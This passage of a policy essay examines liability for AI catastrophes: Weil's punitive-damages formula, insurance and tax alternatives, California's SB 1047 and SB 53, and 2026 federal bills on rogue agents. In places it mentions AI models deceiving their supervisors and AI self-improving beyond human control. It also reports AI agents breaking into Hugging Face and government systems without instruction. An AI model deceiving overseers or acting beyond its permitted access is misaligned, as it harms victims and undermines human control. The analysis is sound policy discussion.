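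But Weil concedes that developers will take too much risk if they are confident that no warning shot will come, and that society would then need other policies. If the chance of a warning shot is 1%, the $500 billion developer expects to pay at most $5 billion for a risk that costs everyone else $80 billion.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. For example, a company could train a model never to deceive patients but leave it just as likely to deceive its supervisors about something more important. Weil told AXRP that this worries him. His formula deals with the problem in theory, because the award grows as the accident becomes less likely, but in practice bankruptcy limits the award. By cutting the chance of a small accident from 10% to 1%, the $500 billion developer would lower its expected payment from $50 billion to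 $5 billion, even if extinction remained exactly as likely. The proposal could therefore reward a company for preventing the small accidents that would have warned of the larger danger.

### Putting a number on N

Weil wants specialists to estimate N by testing the model for each route to catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking a route, and another would estimate the chance that it would take the route if it could. If those chances are 10% and 1%, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, this route adds $1 billion to N. The sum over all the tested routes is a minimum estimate of N, because the testers won't have thought of every route.

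The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked before the release, and hindsight can mislead it in either direction. An accident is evidence that the system was more dangerous than people thought, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the developer will probably withdraw the system. In his post, Weil therefore asks evaluators not to change their probabilities in response to the accident, but he thinks the way a system failed can help show what its developer should have known.

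A juror who can't tell a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from a one-in-100,000 risk can't tell whether N is $80 billion or $800 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk assumes some estimate of its size, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, when it has an actual failure to study. This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator that wants to require a $100 million test doesn't have to choose between $80 billion and $800 billion. It only has to believe that the test would prevent more than $100 million of harm. But it must also know which test to require, and Weil doubts that it would.

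Weil also argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the payment they expect on average. Bankruptcy weakens this argument too. If half of juries would set the total at $20 billion and half at $140 billion, the average is $80 billion. But a developer worth $100 billion would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, for an average of $60 billion.

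Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that developers would learn much from punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Small harms closely related to these risks may be hard to find, courts would improvise their estimates, and companies might decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety measures. With $80 billion at stake, a legal team that lowers the chance of losing by five percentage points is worth $4 billion.

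The economist Robin Hanson has suggested leaving juries less to decide. He calls his proposal "Foom Liability", after a slang word for an AI suddenly improving itself out of human control. As AXRP describes it, a court would compare an accident with a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone, and each item the accident met would multiply the punitive damages by the same factor. If each item tripled the damages, four items would multiply them by 81 and five by 243.

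Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it weights every item equally, and that many items have no clear yes-or-no answer, since a system could be "sorta kinda self-improving". Still, a jury could decide whether a system deceived its supervisors much more easily than it could estimate the probability of extinction, and a developer could read the checklist before releasing a model. Weil would be happy for legislators to enact a simpler version of his own formula, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to design a good one yet.

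### Charging before the accident

If developers had to pay before training or releasing a model, the charge wouldn't depend on warning shots, and it wouldn't have to be ten times N to make up for a 10% chance of collecting it. A company that couldn't pay couldn't train or release the model. The simplest version is a tax that rises with a model's size or with the number of dangerous capabilities it shows in tests.

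Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax, but he thinks a general tax on AI would be poorly targeted. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while one AI model can be far more dangerous than another of the same size. He wants to tax misalignment, meaning a system's tendency to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. He adds that if officials could measure a model's risk accurately before release, they could decide whether to allow it instead of taxing it.

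These are good reasons not to tax size alone. But N is also an estimate of the risk before release, so setting a tax based on N would require much the same information as Weil's juries would need. A jury would be able to see how the system failed, while the tax authority could collect the tax even if no small accident ever happened.

Trout proposes a tax of this kind in the form of government insurance. Any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would put a cost on various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each in a regular survey.

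Respondents would earn money under a scoring system called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly if they expect enough others to do the same. Developers would be tempted to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee and surveying far more independent experts than companies. A developer could still exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees.

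The fees would help fund safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many backers. This would give companies some help with research that also benefits their competitors.

Trout criticises the fees for US government nuclear cover because they depended on a plant's maximum power and gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. The AI scheme could have the same flaw, because Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, and the sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of it. Unless the survey also covers each developer's safeguards, a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one. Trout also acknowledges that a government couldn't pay for an extinction any more than a company could. For that risk, the insurance would be worthless to the public, and only the fee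 could make developers more careful.

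## California's SB 1047 and the liability bills since

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers answer to the state for AI catastrophes. It spelled out what the ordinary duty of reasonable care meant for the most expensive AI models and would have let the state's Attorney General enforce that duty. It did not include strict liability, compulsory insurance or anything like Weil's punitive damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Most proposals since then have concentrated on making lawsuits easier to win.

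### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered large modifications of those models that cost over $10 million. The developer's main duties concerned "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
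- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime
- other harms of similar gravity.

Many crimes require intent or recklessness, and it is unclear how to prove either about a machine. The bill's wording avoided this problem by referring to conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it.

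SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

The bill also would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have covered the decision to release a model, where negligence law leaves a gap. Thorough testing would not have excused a developer that released a model it had found to be unreasonably dangerous.

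### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. This limit therefore depended on the cost of training rather than the harm the model did. If the computing power cost $100 million, a first fine could not exceed $10 million. If that model had a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage, the expected harm was $5 million but the expected fine was at most $100,000. The fine alone would not have given the developer a financial reason to spend $1 million on a safeguard that removed the risk.

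The Attorney General could also ask for damages, though the bill didn't specify whose losses they would cover. Punitive damages were available under California's existing standard, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

SB 1047 would have given victims no new right to sue, but it would have left their rights under other laws in place. It would also have given them better evidence, because developers would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions. California courts generally presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and so causes the kind of injury that the law aims to prevent. A victim might have used this presumption against a developer that never built the required shutdown mechanism. The presumption would have helped less with the general duty of reasonable care, because the victim would have had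 to prove carelessness to show that the developer broke the law.

The bill would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying damages. It would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. If a group of companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, a court could have made the whole group pay, so a developer could not have protected itself by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money. These rules would not have helped if the damages from a disaster were more than the whole group could pay.

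The bill would have added only modestly to what a careless developer might owe, and almost nothing for a careful one. It would have done more to increase the chance that someone discovered the carelessness and sued.

### How the bill changed before the veto

Until August 2024, SB 1047 required a developer's safety plan to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version required reasonable care instead. This was less strict, because a developer might make every reasonable effort and still be unable to give assurance about the result. The new wording was also more predictable, since courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries, and it brought the bill closer to existing negligence law.

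Other amendments that month removed perjury charges over a developer's safety statements. Legislators also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a state agency that would have issued safety guidance. Earlier drafts had let the Attorney General seek fines for violations that hurt nobody. The final text allowed fines against developers for safety violations only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

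Anthropic had asked for changes like these in its "Support If Amended" letter, which proposed replacing "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Legislators would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how companies should prevent them. Deterrence is weakest when the damages would be more than a company could pay, whereas a court order that stops a release works equally well against rich and poor developers.

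After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote that considering safety plans in liability cases would give companies "real incentives" to think about foreseeable risks. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported Anthropic's remaining objections, including one to the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors.

The amendments did not satisfy other critics. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Opponents argued that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was too young to support legal duties. They also feared that companies would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter.

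The fear about open models had some basis, because the developer's duties extended to some copies that other people had altered, including by removing safeguards. However, the developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. The argument about immature science was stronger against "reasonable assurance" than against the final text's standard of reasonable care, because reasonable care depends on what developers can know at the time.

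Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than the risk of their use, so it would cover a large model in a harmless setting but not a small model in a dangerous one. This is a reasonable criticism of the threshold for the bill's safety duties, but not of liability in general, since a rule that imposes liability after harm occurs doesn't require anyone to determine beforehand which models are dangerous.

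California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. Under the bill as KQED described it before it passed, the biggest companies must disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, and employees who report dangers get legal protection. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives victims no new right to compensation, so it does not make developers pay for harm. But its disclosures, like SB 1047's safety plans, may help victims prove negligence under existing law.

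### Treating AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*) in September 2025. The bill would apply product liability, the law covering harm from defective products such as faulty brakes, to AI systems, and would let victims sue under federal law. It went to the Judiciary Committee.

National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty, and strict liability as grounds for suing a developer. Companies that deploy someone else's system could be liable if they modified or misused it. They could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent. This condition would give the victim some protection against a developer that cannot pay.

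Strict product liability is narrower than strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but does have to prove that the product was defective. In many states, a victim who blames the design must also show that a safer one was feasible. Suppose nobody knows how to make a model safer yet, and the only precaution is to wait six months for better tools. The victim might struggle to prove a design defect, but would win under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities.

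The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill on product liability for legislators to adopt. It would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else made substantial and unforeseeable changes to the AI model. A company could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. The bill lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model was defective, including whether people had ways to control it.

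The institute would let victims sue developers, distributors and deployers jointly, and divide the final cost according to what each contributed to the harm. It would also void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. SB 1047 had a similar rule. Without one, a large developer can make small customers accept the risk as a condition of using its model.

A new European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for certain harms caused by defects in products sold after December 9, 2026, even without proof of fault.

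### The rogue-agent bills of autumn 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI companies later disclosed other break-ins, including into government websites.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm explained why criminal law might not cover harm caused by rogue AI agents. As Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported, hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human criminals. If an agent breaks into a bank without being told to, its developer may not have intended any crime. Ohm thought consumer protection and tort law could still support civil cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

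Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

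Roll Call described the developer's offence as reckless design, which would be harder to prove. A reckless developer knows about a serious risk and ignores it. Under a "should have known" standard, a developer that never tested its agent's hacking skills could also be liable. A recklessness standard could therefore give companies a reason not to look for risks.

Compensation for victims would depend on the bill's exact wording. The existing hacking law lets some victims sue for their losses, but it bars suits over the negligent design of software. Unless the bill overrides that bar for AI agents, victims may be unable to sue under the new standard for developers, leaving only prosecutors to enforce it.

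Prosecution has one big advantage over damages, because executives may fear prison even if their company can't pay a $1 trillion judgment. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, and that risk is much closer than damages to the personal exposure Taleb wants. But prosecutors would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and it may be hard to show who was responsible in a company with thousands of employees.

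On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which focuses on compensation. Wu reported that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by the developers' agents (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would bring the case | What they would have to prove |
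|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (final text) | Developers of the costliest models | California's Attorney General | A breach of the safety rules, which mostly required reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Victims and government lawyers | A defect, a missing warning or a broken warranty |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Victims, alongside existing state claims | A defect |
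| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents | Federal and state attorneys general, and possibly victims | For developers, poor safeguards and a hacking ability they knew or should have known about |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers of AI agents | Victims | Less than under current law |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any federal bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

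Several Republican senators at the September hearing worried that new rules would help China overtake the United States. Liability doesn't have to favour Chinese companies, because anyone who sells AI in the United States can be sued there in principle. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register a US agent whom victims could serve with a lawsuit. Collecting damages would be harder if the developer had no US assets.

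### Can liability replace regulation?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, favour existing liability law over new rules. The White House has paired this approach with voluntary safety commitments, which AI executives signed in late September and Trump called "morally binding". No regulator can enforce a moral commitment, but a victim might use one as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

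The best argument for this approach is that judges can apply old principles to dangers that no legislator foresaw. But the argument depends on current law being good enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported experts' doubts that US law covers rogue agents. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. His disagreement with the White House is significant because he wants tort law to be the centrepiece of AI governance, yet thinks that lawsuits under current law would deter developers too little.

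Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller role than Weil does, as a way to fill gaps where regulation is missing or inadequate. The disagreement is partly about whether officials know which safety measures work. Weil doubts that they do, but officials who know of a good measure can require it without waiting for an accident.

Shavell, who analysed the judgment-proof problem, compared liability and regulation in a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risk, and it saves the cost of supervising companies that never hurt anyone. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI has features that favour each approach, so which one works better depends on the size of the accident.

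A large developer could pay for a $1 billion hack by its AI agent, and it would know far more about the agent than any official. Liability should therefore work fairly well if victims can trace the attack and prove their case. But a developer could never pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent one. A regulator who knew of a worthwhile precaution could order the developer to take it.

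The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has good grounds for calling the choice between liability and regulation false, because each can make the other work better. Mandatory incident reports give victims evidence, and lawsuits can uncover documents that regulators have never seen. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. Most tort law is state law, so victims could be worse off if the override covered their claims and the federal duty gave them no right to sue.

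### Shields for developers that meet a standard

A liability shield protects a company from some lawsuits, often in return for meeting a safety standard. The RISE Act of 2025, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect AI developers in some cases when professionals such as doctors or lawyers make errors using the developers' products. The bill would still allow state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A patient could also sue the doctor for malpractice, but the doctor can do little about a hidden flaw in the model.

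Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposes wider legal protection for developers that earn a safety certificate from a private body authorised by the government. Certified developers would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse. Developers would know what was required of them, and experts could update the standards faster than a legislature could. But private certifiers might compete for business by being lenient, so the scheme would depend on the government's willingness to remove those that did.

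Even a good certificate could discourage extra care. Suppose a certified developer could spend $50 million on a safeguard that the certificate doesn't require but that would prevent $200 million of expected harm from misuse. The developer would add the safeguard if it had to pay for the harm, but not if the certificate shielded it from liability. The loss is largest if the shield replaces strict liability. Under negligence, a court might have excused the developer anyway if few of its competitors used the safeguard, and in that case a demanding certificate could be an improvement.

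Bessent rejected a liability shield in September 2026. That is the more consistent position for an opponent of new rules, because a shield would weaken the lawsuits that are supposed to take the place of those rules.

SB 1047 had offered a compromise. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good plan would have helped in court, but a victim's lawyer or the Attorney General could still have argued that the developer should have done more.
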